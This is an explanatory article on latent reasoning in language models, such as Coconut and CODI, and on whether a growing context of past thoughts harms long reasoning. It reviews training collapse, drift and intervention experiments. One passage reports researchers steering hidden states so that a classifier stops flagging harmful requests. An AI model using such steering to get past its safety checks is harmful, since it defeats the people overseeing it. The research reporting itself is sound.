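# Why feeding a model's past thoughts back as growing context can hurt long reasoning

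## What does it mean to feed a model's thoughts back to it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It usually does better on multi-step problems when it works through the steps before answering, which requires carrying each intermediate result forward. Models commonly do this by writing the result down and reading it again at the next step. Some experimental systems instead feed the model a vector, a long list of numbers from its own internal computation. In both cases, the model's input grows as the reasoning goes on. The growing input lets the model compute for longer, but there is evidence that past some point it also makes the reasoning worse.

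A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context is the prompt plus everything added to it since, and the model uses it to compute its next step. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the context through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each position in the context, called the hidden state of that position.

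Attention is the operation through which one position takes in information from others. Each layer turns every hidden state into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. Position i compares its query with the key of every position it may read, and takes a weighted average of the values:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The weights add up to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. If one relevant position scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the relevant one gets about 60 per cent of the weight when there are 100 others and about 13 per cent when there are 1,000. A trained model can learn larger gaps between scores, so this dilution is a risk, not a certainty. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads, and a passage's attention share is the fraction of a head's total weight that falls on it.

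The keys and values of earlier positions don't change when a new position is added, so the system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a pair of matrices with one row for each position, so it grows with the context.

### Why a transformer has to reuse its output

Every token gets one pass through the same stack of layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured how much step-by-step computation that pass allows. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations in which each depends on the one before it. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the chain is at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T operations long, where T is the number of tokens in the context. Filling the context to its maximum length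 adds only 120 operations to that limit, bringing it to 4,490. A longer context therefore gives the model much more text to process but hardly lengthens the serial computation behind any one token.

The KV cache preserves intermediate results, so later tokens can partly pick up where earlier ones stopped. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the limits in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Later positions can read a result from layer 10 only in the layers above 10. The result can never return to layer 1 for further processing, and the output of the top layer never enters the cache. Only the chosen token goes back to the bottom of the stack. Zhu and colleagues put a token at about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

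Some problems need more sequential steps than a model can perform in one pass through its layers. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, gives the example of a computer program with conditional jumps, where you can't tell whether an instruction will run until the previous one has finished. The number of steps that must be done in order grows with the program, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. The same limit appears in arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only on answers struggled with three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. After training on written working, it was close to perfect.

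Developers could build deeper stacks, but so far they have mostly let models write more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts operations somewhat differently and finds that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 operations. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

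### Three ways to carry a result forward

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, uses the following problem. A team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and each member then recruits another 2. How large is the team? The working has three lines: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The last line uses the 8 again, after the model has computed the 16.

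Appending text produces chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model runs over the prompt x, picks a token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs again. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, write the rule as fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · TF(fᵏ(x)), where TF is the transformer and the dot attaches its new token to the sequence so far. Each line of working takes up several tokens, each with its own position in the context. When the model reaches the third line, it can still attend to the 8 in the first.

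*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that appends hidden states to the context in place of words. A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model processes the question and the marker, and the top layer produces a hidden state at the marker's position. Coconut uses this vector as the next input and calls it a latent thought, z₁. An ordinary model would instead turn the vector into a probability for every possible token, pick one, discard the vector, and use the chosen token's embedding (the vector that stands for it at the bottom of the stack) as the next input. Another pass through all the layers, called a latent step, produces z₂ at the next position, and these steps repeat until a closing marker returns the model to text.

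A Coconut model uses a fixed number of latent thoughts, which was six in Hao and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics. They also tried a small classifier that ends the latent phase, and it worked about equally well. Training teaches the model to reason in latent thoughts by replacing written steps with them one stage at a time.

In symbols, the procedure is

zₜ₊₁ = f(x, z₁, …, zₜ)

and the whole list inside the brackets matters. Hao and colleagues define the input at each latent step as the embeddings of the prompt followed by every hidden state since the opening marker. Nothing drops out. Each latent thought leaves keys and values in the cache at every layer, every later position can read them through attention, and the context grows by one position per latent step. Coconut uses fewer positions than written reasoning, since one or two latent thoughts stand in for a whole line of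 working, but it accumulates them in the same manner.

Xu and Sato's full definition of Coconut, in the appendix of their paper, attaches each new hidden-state vector to the end of the sequence, just as their definition of chain of thought does with tokens. This is easy to miss because the body of the paper writes the next state as a function of the prompt and the current hidden state, which looks like replacement. The phrase "feeding the hidden state back" can also suggest a single vector that is replaced at each step.

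Cywinski and colleagues examined what such vectors hold in CODI, a latent reasoning model that also appends its thoughts, which they trained from Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it six latent steps (seven vectors, counting the one at the opening marker). Using the logit lens, a tool that converts a hidden state into the tokens it makes most likely, they found the 8 in the third vector and the 16 in the fifth. No vector held the 24, because the training examples left out the final line and the model computed that number while answering. Replacing the last two vectors, which came after the 16, with random ones did not lower accuracy.

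Overwriting follows a different rule:

sₜ₊₁ = g(x, sₜ)

The model keeps a state of fixed size, computes a new one from the prompt and the old one, and then discards the old one. Recurrent neural networks, an older design for handling sequences, work like this. Keiblinger writes their rule as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is a new piece of input at each step, whereas a reasoning model would return to the same problem each time. Looped transformers apply the idea in current architectures by passing hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. Their state contains one vector for each position of the prompt, so it grows with the length of the prompt but not with the number of loops. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents another recurrent design and contrasts its static context size with the growing context of written reasoning.

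The table shows how all three methods work through the recruitment problem. It shows each latent step completing exactly one line of working, which is tidier than what CODI does.

| After | Appending text | Appending latent thoughts | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading the problem | x | x | x and an initial state s₀ |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | x, "3 + 5 = 8" | x, z₁ (8) | x, s₁ (8) |
| 8 × 2 = 16 | x, "3 + 5 = 8", "8 × 2 = 16" | x, z₁ (8), z₂ (16) | x, s₂ (has to hold both 8 and 16) |
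| 8 + 16 = 24 | x and all three lines | x, z₁ (8), z₂ (16), z₃ (24) | x, s₃ (24 is enough) |

The methods first differ at the second line of working. An appending model can compute the 16 and leave the 8 where it is, but an overwriting model has to copy the 8 into its new state along with the 16, before any step uses it. This is easy with one number, but with hundreds of interim results, a fixed-size state has to leave some out, and the model must have learned which ones it can drop.

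Appending avoids that choice, but it cannot remove anything. If the model wrongly writes 9 on the first line, the 9 stays in the context even when a later line corrects it. An overwriting model can replace the wrong number, though it may not always do so.

A model can have a recurrent connection without overwriting its earlier states. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues combines each written token with the previous top-layer hidden state and sends both to the bottom of the stack. Earlier states remain in the KV cache, and Wang and colleagues write that the design has "no mutable register". Compaction falls between appending and overwriting, because the system appends for a while, then replaces the long context with a shorter summary or extract and continues from that.

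### Five claims inside one

The statement that a growing context hurts reasoning combines at least five claims. They need different experiments, and a result that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

Later thoughts may be poor, or the model may not use them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, report that early latent steps form candidate results, while later ones mainly reorganise those candidates and can weaken the support for the correct one. This decline alone doesn't show that the growing context is the cause, because each latent step also applies the network again to its own output, and repetition alone can do damage. Wang and colleagues ran their model many times over the same positions, so the context did not grow. After training with at most two passes, the model's loss still became unstable when it ran more. When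 3 per cent of the training batches used three passes, the loss stayed flat through 30 passes. To test whether late thoughts are useful, researchers can stop the latent phase early or replace those thoughts with noise, and see whether accuracy changes.

Whether a model uses a fact may depend on where the fact is in the context, as well as on how long the context is. Each new line of working pushes earlier text further back. The 8 is the newest item after the first line, but in a long derivation it may end up thousands of tokens back, with the question even further back. An experiment can isolate the effect of position by moving the same fact around while keeping the length constant.

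Length could also reduce accuracy even when the fact is well placed in the context and the model can repeat it on request. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) states this as a formal hypothesis that, with the same weights, a model behaves better on a short context than on that context plus substantial extra text, even when that text is the model's own earlier output. Competition for attention weight is one possible mechanism. This loss would occur before the context reaches its maximum number of tokens, a separate limit that *InftyThink+* (2026) treats as a fundamental constraint on current reasoning models. A fair test of the hypothesis adds irrelevant material to the context and changes nothing else.

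A model might instead reduce its reasoning effort, the number of thinking tokens it uses before answering, as problems get harder or its context fills up. In the recruitment problem, the model would stop at 16 and give that as its answer. Accuracy would fall even if the model read the record correctly. Counting tokens reveals the drop in effort, but showing that the drop caused the failure also requires checking whether the model had tokens left and whether using more would have helped.

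Mistakes in the record can also affect later reasoning. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that later computation uses a latent thought without checking whether it still respects the terms of the problem. A missing or distorted constraint can influence the steps that follow, and the final answer may still look plausible. If the first line of the example wrongly yields 9, the next two yield 18 and 27, each correct given the one before. This is ordinary error propagation, which can also happen with an overwritten state. Self-conditioning is the stronger claim that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in the context, even at steps that do not depend on the wrong value. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to compare contexts of equal length, with and without planted mistakes, at a later step whose correct answer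 does not depend on those mistakes.

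## Does adding more latent thoughts improve the answer?

On school arithmetic, models usually do better with six latent thoughts than with three or four. Beyond six, the gains become unreliable, and some training runs collapse at eight or ten. This fits the claim that later thoughts are poor, but it doesn't show that the growing context is the cause, because researchers have scaled the same design, which appends each thought to the context, to sixteen latent thoughts by changing only how they train the model.

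### How Coconut learns to think without words

Hao and colleagues started from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and from practice problems that came with written working. In the first stage, the model learned to write out all the steps. In each later stage, they replaced one more written step, beginning with the earliest, with a fixed number of latent thoughts, c. With c = 2, the recruitment problem would go through these stages:

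| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | "3 + 5 = 8", "8 × 2 = 16", "8 + 16 = 24", answer 24 |
| 1 | z₁, z₂, "8 × 2 = 16", "8 + 16 = 24", answer 24 |
| 2 | z₁ to z₄, "8 + 16 = 24", answer 24 |
| 3 | z₁ to z₆, answer 24 |

Training on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, used three such stages with c = 2, giving six latent thoughts. Some of these problems take more than three steps, so a final stage kept the six latent thoughts and deleted any remaining written steps.

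This procedure doesn't specify what a latent thought should contain. The training loss covers only the text after the question and the latent thoughts, so a latent thought improves only if it makes that text easier to predict. By the last stage, a few answer tokens provide the only training signal for all six latent thoughts. Training is also slow because each latent thought depends on the one before it, so n of them take n + 1 passes through the model.

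Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, with rules such as "every terpus is a brimpus". ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from the rules. ProsQA, which they built, asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to, and has more dead ends. They used one latent thought per step on both, six in total. They also trained several comparison models to find out where the gains came from. One went through the same stages but used pause tokens, which are placeholders with no content of their own, in place of latent thoughts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

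| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Latent thoughts from the start, no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but the latent thoughts explain little of that lead, because a model trained in the same stages without latent thoughts reached 95.5 per cent. GSM8K is a better test of the thoughts. Coconut beat the pause-token model there by 10 points, though it scored almost 9 points below written reasoning.

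On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues also varied c, the number of latent thoughts per step. Accuracy rose steadily as c went from zero to two. At three per step, or nine in all, accuracy dropped slightly and varied more between runs. The loss spiked sharply during training when three new latent thoughts were added at once, especially at the move to the final stage. They suggest adding the thoughts one at a time while deleting less text. Their explanation concerns the size of the jump between stages, so nine latent thoughts might work well with a gentler schedule.

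Larger models gained less. Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.0 per cent when answering directly and 31.7 per cent with one latent thought per step, while Llama 3 8B rose from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues think that models with more language training may be harder to switch to reasoning in latent thoughts.

### Where training breaks down

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, increased the number of latent thoughts further. They count them in pairs because Coconut uses two for each written step on GSM8K. As they added pairs during training, accuracy generally improved up to the fourth. After the fifth pair, or ten latent thoughts in total, it fell as low as 12.5 per cent and then fluctuated. That low was below the 19.1 per cent GPT-2 scored in their tests with no reasoning.

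Ten latent thoughts don't always cause a collapse. Wei and colleagues measured both a healthy model and a failed one with five pairs. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut with up to ten latent thoughts as a baseline. GPT-2 reached 36.5 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above Hao and colleagues' result with six. The same method did badly on Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored 15.7 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 12.0, although with written reasoning they reached 59.8 and 71.3. A fixed limit on the number of latent thoughts would not explain such different results with the same number.

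Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the weak training signal. They add a second network, a decoder, which receives one latent thought at a time and has to write out the corresponding line of working. If it can't recover "8 × 2 = 16" from a latent thought, training adjusts that thought. The decoder is used only in training, so the finished model appends latent thoughts exactly as Coconut does. On GPT-2, adding the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent, above the 42.7 per cent for written reasoning. It also kept training stable up to eight pairs, or sixteen latent thoughts, where ordinary Coconut was unstable. The context grows at the same rate with and without the decoder, so context growth alone can't explain the collapse.

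Another change to the training data also helped, without adding latent thoughts. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, noticed that a fully trained Coconut model had lost skills learned in earlier training stages. When given only a few latent thoughts, it often skipped to an answer instead of writing out the remaining steps. They mixed examples from earlier stages into the later ones, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1 to 41.1 per cent. On a version of the data with the reasoning written in ordinary sentences, it rose from 24.9 to 33.5 per cent. Some of Coconut's disadvantage against written reasoning therefore came from its training schedule.

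CODI, which learns in a single stage by imitating its own written reasoning, also loses accuracy at a similar point. Li and colleagues trained versions of it with different numbers of latent thoughts, and accuracy fell sharply at eight, to the lowest of any number they tried. Their own method, which compares the whole set of latent thoughts with the whole written solution during training, did best with six or seven and remained competitive at eight.

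### Stopping a trained model early

All those comparisons are between separately trained models. Chen and colleagues instead took six trained models and made each one answer after fewer latent thoughts than usual. The table shows the models' accuracy after four, five and six latent thoughts. SVAMP is a set of simpler word problems.

| Model | GSM8K: 4, 5, 6 thoughts | SVAMP: 4, 5, 6 thoughts |
|---|---|---|
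| GPT-2, Coconut | 21.0, 25.8, 27.1 | 30.5, 30.5, 31.4 |
| GPT-2, Coconut with SIM-CoT | 27.9, 34.6, 38.2 | 40.1, 40.0, 40.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 36.6, 41.2, 42.1 | 41.5, 41.0, 41.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI with SIM-CoT | 35.3, 39.1, 39.2 | 41.3, 40.6, 40.0 |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 48.0, 54.7, 55.5 | 61.1, 61.6, 61.1 |
| Llama 1B, CODI with SIM-CoT | 51.1, 54.6, 55.6 | 61.5, 61.1, 61.1 |

On GSM8K, every model improves when it uses six latent thoughts instead of four. Coconut with SIM-CoT, which was trained to use ten, reaches 44.7 per cent with ten. On SVAMP, the extra thoughts change little, and one model loses 1.3 points. The difference between the benchmarks is probably due to difficulty. Wei and colleagues put the average SVAMP problem at about 1.2 reasoning steps, so a model has little left to work out after four latent thoughts.

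Chen and colleagues conclude that running all the latent steps can make answers worse, although these figures don't look like evidence of that. They base this partly on a different comparison. For each problem, they checked every stopping point and chose the first one that gave a correct answer, if any did. Accuracy under this rule is well above accuracy at the full length, which shows that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then give a wrong one after more steps.

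But the rule can be applied only when the correct answer is already known, and it would show a gain even if the later steps did no harm on average. Suppose a model made an independent guess at each of six stopping points and was right 40 per cent of the time. It would be right at least once on 95 per cent of problems, though no stopping point was better than any other. Real answers at neighbouring steps are much more alike than independent guesses, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

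A fairer test uses only what the model knows at the time. Chen and colleagues define Gₜ as the probability of a correct answer if the model stops after step t, and the remaining progress as

Ωₜ = max(G₁, …, G_K) − max(G₁, …, Gₜ)

where K is the full number of steps. If G runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, then Ω is 0.2 after the second step and zero after the third. Continuing past the third step can't improve on the best result so far, and in this case the model ends 0.2 below it. In all six models, most problems had no remaining progress after three steps. That figure includes problems the models never solved, however, because Ω is zero from the start if G never rises.

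Since Ω depends on future steps, Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate it from the latent thoughts so far, and used the estimate to decide how many more to allow. This reduced the number of latent steps by 11 to 29 per cent. On GSM8K, it improved accuracy by 0 to 2.3 points compared with running all the steps. The largest gain on any test was 7.2 points, for Coconut on MultiArith, another set of word problems. Running too long therefore does harm accuracy, but only slightly for most of these models, at least within the number of steps they were trained on.

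The improvement from four steps to six may also overstate how much the last two thoughts contribute. A model trained to answer after six latent thoughts might do worse after four simply because it wasn't trained to stop there. Cywinski and colleagues' test with random vectors, which did not lower CODI's accuracy, removed the content of the thoughts but kept the usual number of positions, whereas stopping early removes both content and positions.

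Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent steps in four kinds of model, again after training. More steps generally raised GSM8K accuracy for all four. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for three of them, even with no latent steps. The exception was CoLaR, which trains each latent thought to match an average of several written tokens. Cui and colleagues conclude that the other three had learned a shortcut from the ProsQA question to its answer. This agrees with the 95.5 per cent accuracy that Hao and colleagues got on ProsQA from a model trained in stages without latent thoughts.

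Hao and colleagues reported that ProsQA accuracy rises as Coconut uses more latent thoughts, which seems to contradict this. In their test, though, the model wrote out any steps it hadn't done in latent form. Fewer latent thoughts therefore meant more written steps, which often relied on rules that didn't exist or led to the wrong category. Their results show that latent steps were better than written ones on these puzzles, but not whether a longer latent phase is better than a shorter one when nothing else changes.

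### Do latent thoughts become copies of one another?

If each new latent thought repeats the previous one, adding more can't add new information. To check for this repetition, Wei and colleagues measured the average distance between pairs of latent vectors. In healthy models, the distance grew from 20.3 with one pair of latent thoughts to 28.3 with five. In the failed model with five pairs, it was 4.2. Its vectors had also moved away from the region where the model's word embeddings lie. When converted into tokens, they gave mostly numbers and almost no operators such as + and −, so they no longer encoded what to do with the numbers.

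The latent thoughts in the healthy models stayed distinct as their number increased. If each added thought made the next one a little worse, they would have grown steadily more alike. In one failed run, the thoughts became very similar. But Wei and colleagues measured both similarity and accuracy in that run, so the similarity could be either a cause or a symptom of the failure.

Li and colleagues found milder repetition in models that work. They measured the cosine similarity between latent thoughts in GPT-2 with six latent thoughts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. CODI's thoughts formed two alternating groups. Similarity averaged 0.69 among the odd-numbered thoughts and 0.80 among the even-numbered ones, but only 0.25 between the groups. In CODI with SIM-CoT, the last three thoughts were more alike than the first three, with an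 average similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.59.

In one of their examples of such repetition, Janet pays $500 for materials, $800 to a jeweller, and another 10 per cent of the total for insurance. The working is 500 + 800 = 1300, 10 per cent of 1300 = 130, and 1300 + 130 = 1430. In CODI, the second, fourth and sixth latent thoughts all pointed to 130. In SIM-CoT, the last three gave the same list of tokens, with 1300 first. Both models answered 1330. The model trained with Li and colleagues' method had 1300 in its second latent thought and 130 in its fourth, and answered 1430.

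The trouble in the jewellery problem is that CODI put the same number in every even position. The alternating pattern isn't a fault in itself, since Cywinski and colleagues also found CODI's interim results in alternate vectors, the third and the fifth, and Li and colleagues' successful example has a similar arrangement.

SIM-CoT's last latent thoughts repeat because they seldom have a step to encode. The decoder matches each latent thought to one written step, and 99 per cent of the training problems have fewer than six steps. This repetition wastes positions but doesn't necessarily lower accuracy much. In the same study, SIM-CoT scored 42.1 per cent on GSM8K and CODI scored 40.9 per cent, both close to the 42.5 per cent for written reasoning.

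### Do they drift away from their targets?

Errors could also build up, because each latent thought is computed from the ones before it and a small mistake early on might grow. Measuring this requires knowing what each latent thought should have been, and Coconut has no such target. Some models that reason about images do have one, because they learn to produce latent thoughts that match the encoding of a helpful intermediate picture, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photograph.

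In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors accumulate in LVR, one of these models. They first let it generate seven latent thoughts from its own earlier ones. They then repeated the test with the correct targets in place of some or all of the earlier thoughts, a procedure called partial teacher forcing. The table shows the cosine similarity between each prediction and its target.

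| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads its own earlier thoughts | .484 | .495 | .482 | .488 | .469 | .449 | .430 |
| Model reads the correct earlier thoughts | .484 | .507 | .522 | .539 | .520 | .493 | .478 |
| Difference | 0 | .012 | .040 | .051 | .051 | .044 | .048 |

Giving the model correct earlier thoughts improves its later predictions, so error does accumulate. But the difference stops growing after the fourth position. From there to the seventh, similarity falls by .058 when the model reads its own thoughts and by .061 when it reads the correct ones. Accumulated error can't explain this part of the decline, which also occurs when the earlier thoughts are correct. The later targets may be harder to predict. The first prediction is also poor, at .484, even though there are no earlier latent thoughts to introduce error.

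Viveiros and colleagues also compared predictions with targets in three other image-reasoning systems. In all four systems, predictions for different images closely resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.82 and 0.98. The targets varied much more in three of the four. The researchers ranked the targets of 300 problems by their similarity to a given prediction, and the correct target was in the top ten at most 10 per cent of the time. Successive latent thoughts for the same image also grew more alike.

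A latent thought's distance from its target is a weak guide to whether the answer is right, because drift lowers accuracy only if the model relies on the thoughts that have drifted. These systems mostly make little use of their latent thoughts, and supplying the exact targets raised their accuracy by at most four points. Exact targets helped much more in a model trained on shape-rotation puzzles, where the intermediate picture contains information that is hard to get from the question. That model answered 86 per cent correctly with exact targets and 33 per cent with its own latent thoughts, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

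In text models, researchers can measure how much the latent state changes from step to step. Chen and colleagues found that it often keeps changing substantially after further steps stop being useful, so the amount of change alone doesn't distinguish progress from revision. When they used a slowdown in this change to decide when to stop, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.7 points lower than when they used their estimate of remaining progress.

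### Do late steps only reshuffle earlier results?

A latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once, because the model doesn't have to choose a word. In one of Hao and colleagues' ProsQA examples, after the first latent thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. Writing "lempus" would have committed the model to the wrong path. Across the test set, several candidates had substantial support after the first latent thought, and the leading one was further ahead after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a problem one level at a time.

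Chen and colleagues followed the candidates through six latent steps in a version of Coconut trained on ProsQA. Categories close to the starting point gained support early and more distant ones later, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between distance and step. This is good evidence that latent reasoning does not degenerate into noise as soon as it starts.

Once the correct answer was in the lead, few new candidates appeared, but the model kept shifting support among the existing ones. Later steps corrected wrong answers at a rate of 16.1 per cent and overturned correct ones at a rate of 15.6 per cent, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is the best evidence that late steps change answers without improving them overall. However, it comes from ProsQA, where the answer hardly depends on the latent steps in most of the models Cui and colleagues tested.

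Evidence from arithmetic suggests that the number of candidates shrinks with more latent steps. Cui and colleagues tested their improved version of Coconut on GSM8K. They ran the first few steps in latent form, then had the model write the rest 100 times with random variation. The 100 attempts produced an average of 28 different final answers after one latent step and 16 after five. A true breadth-first search would keep adding branches, so the model must be discarding some.

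Latent reasoning wasn't especially good at discarding wrong possibilities. The share of problems answered correctly at least once in 100 attempts fell from 82 per cent after one latent step to 69 per cent after five. The share where the most common answer was correct fell from 44.2 to 39.4 per cent. When the model wrote out all its steps, fixing the first five instead of the first one lowered the share with a correct most common answer by only half a point, from 44.1 to 43.6. Latent reasoning kept more possibilities open than writing did, but gave the correct one too little weight. Each extra latent step in this experiment replaced a written one, so the decline shows the effect of replacing text. Testing whether extra latent steps do harm would require adding them while keeping the amount of writing the same.

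Reshuffling fits the stopping results better than copying or drift does. An easy problem may need only two or three latent steps, while a harder one needs all six. Any fixed number of steps is then too many for some problems and too few for others, and average accuracy can keep rising even as some correct answers become wrong.

### Ten positions are not a long context

In these experiments, problems appear after very few additions to the context, whereas studies of long contexts usually measure losses over thousands of tokens. Hao and colleagues saw instability with nine latent thoughts, Wei and colleagues with ten, and Li and colleagues with eight. LVR's predictions worsened after the fourth latent thought.

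When GPT-2 reasoned in written text in the same experiments, it generated an average of 25 tokens per problem on GSM8K and answered 42.9 per cent correctly. On ProntoQA, it averaged 92.5 tokens and answered 98.8 per cent correctly. If adding ten positions were enough to overload its attention, these longer additions should have hurt it more. For the image models, Viveiros and colleagues note that a block of six to twelve latent thoughts takes up a tiny fraction of the tokens that the picture does. The block barely lengthens the context, but its later thoughts are still worse.

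The attention formula leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example with 100 irrelevant positions, adding ten more would lower the relevant position's share of the attention weight only from 60 to 57 per cent. A drop that small is unlikely to make a working model do worse than answering directly.

Ten added positions could matter more if each attracted as much attention as the relevant one, whose share would then fall to about 9 per cent. Near-copies of a misleading latent thought might attract that much attention, since similar vectors tend to produce similar keys. The loss would then come from what the added positions contain and how strongly they match the query, and it would also occur in a short context.

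Repeated computation is another possible cause, since it can hurt performance even when the context doesn't grow, as it did in the full-bandwidth transformer. Some looped transformers also get worse after too many loops, possibly because their training didn't prepare them for so many repetitions.

Long contexts could still harm latent reasoning in a separate way once there are enough latent thoughts. Wei and colleagues used sixteen, the most in any of these text experiments. A latent context would need hundreds of times as many to reach the length at which written contexts cause trouble.

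## Does the model use the latent thoughts it has stored?

Whether a model uses its stored thoughts depends on the task. Latent reasoning models need at least some of them for arithmetic. On logic puzzles, a general-knowledge test and chess, models did about as well when researchers removed the thoughts or replaced them with meaningless ones.

A latent thought can affect an answer only if later steps use it. If a model answers just as well with another problem's thoughts in its context, its own thoughts can't be helping much, and mistakes in those thoughts can't be the main reason for its wrong answers. Useless thoughts could still do harm by drawing attention away from the question, but then removing them should raise accuracy, and in these tests it doesn't.

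### Changing a thought and watching the answer

To test whether a model uses a latent thought, researchers change the thought, leave everything else alone, and compare the new answer with the old one. Finding the right number in the thought isn't enough to show that the model uses it, because the model might leave the number in the cache and work out the answer from the question by another route.

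Replacing the stored thoughts with thoughts from another problem gives the model realistic vectors with the wrong content. Random vectors of the usual size remove the content but keep the positions, while deleting the thoughts removes both. Zeros also remove the content, but the model saw nothing like them in training, so a wrong answer may only mean that the input was unfamiliar. In every case the model can still read the question and may be able to recompute what it lost.

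In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between problems in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on ProntoQA, either to write out their reasoning or to use five latent thoughts, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Written: accuracy before, after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before, after | Latent: answers changed |
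|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping written reasoning ruined the answers, while swapping latent thoughts hardly affected them. The two results are not fully comparable, though, because a written solution to another question may name an option outright, which would mislead any model that followed it. The model also learned to produce latent thoughts by training on puzzles about invented categories, so there was little reason to expect them to help with general knowledge.

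In a second test, Zhang and colleagues nudged hidden states so that a small classifier would no longer label a harmful request as harmful. In the two Llama models, this had the intended effect on the output in 50 and 58 per cent of cases when applied to the written tokens, but in 5 and 0 per cent when applied to the latent thoughts. Qwen's rates were close, at 11.9 per cent for written tokens and 9.6 per cent for latent thoughts. The test shows whether latent thoughts influence how a model responds to a request, not whether they hold steps of reasoning.

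Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut training encourages shortcuts. When option C was correct for about 75 per cent of the training questions, C made up about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers, compared with roughly 30 per cent after training on the original data. But the experiment only tested models with Coconut training, so it's unclear whether a model trained on written reasoning would have been less biased towards C.

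### Four thoughts in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran a fuller set of tests on a chess model built from Qwen3 14B. The model learned to write a five-part explanation before each move. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two parts with two latent thoughts each. Replacing a third part cut the share of legal moves from 48 to 19 per cent, so the final model kept four thoughts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves then raised its share of legal moves to about 60 per cent. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning, and in a larger test afterwards.

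| In the four latent positions | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions deleted) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference, before or after reinforcement learning. One reason is that the thoughts were nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. Kshirsagar averaged away the remaining differences, which could still have mattered, and the results didn't change. Deleting the thoughts made the model slightly worse, so the four extra positions weren't interfering with its attention.

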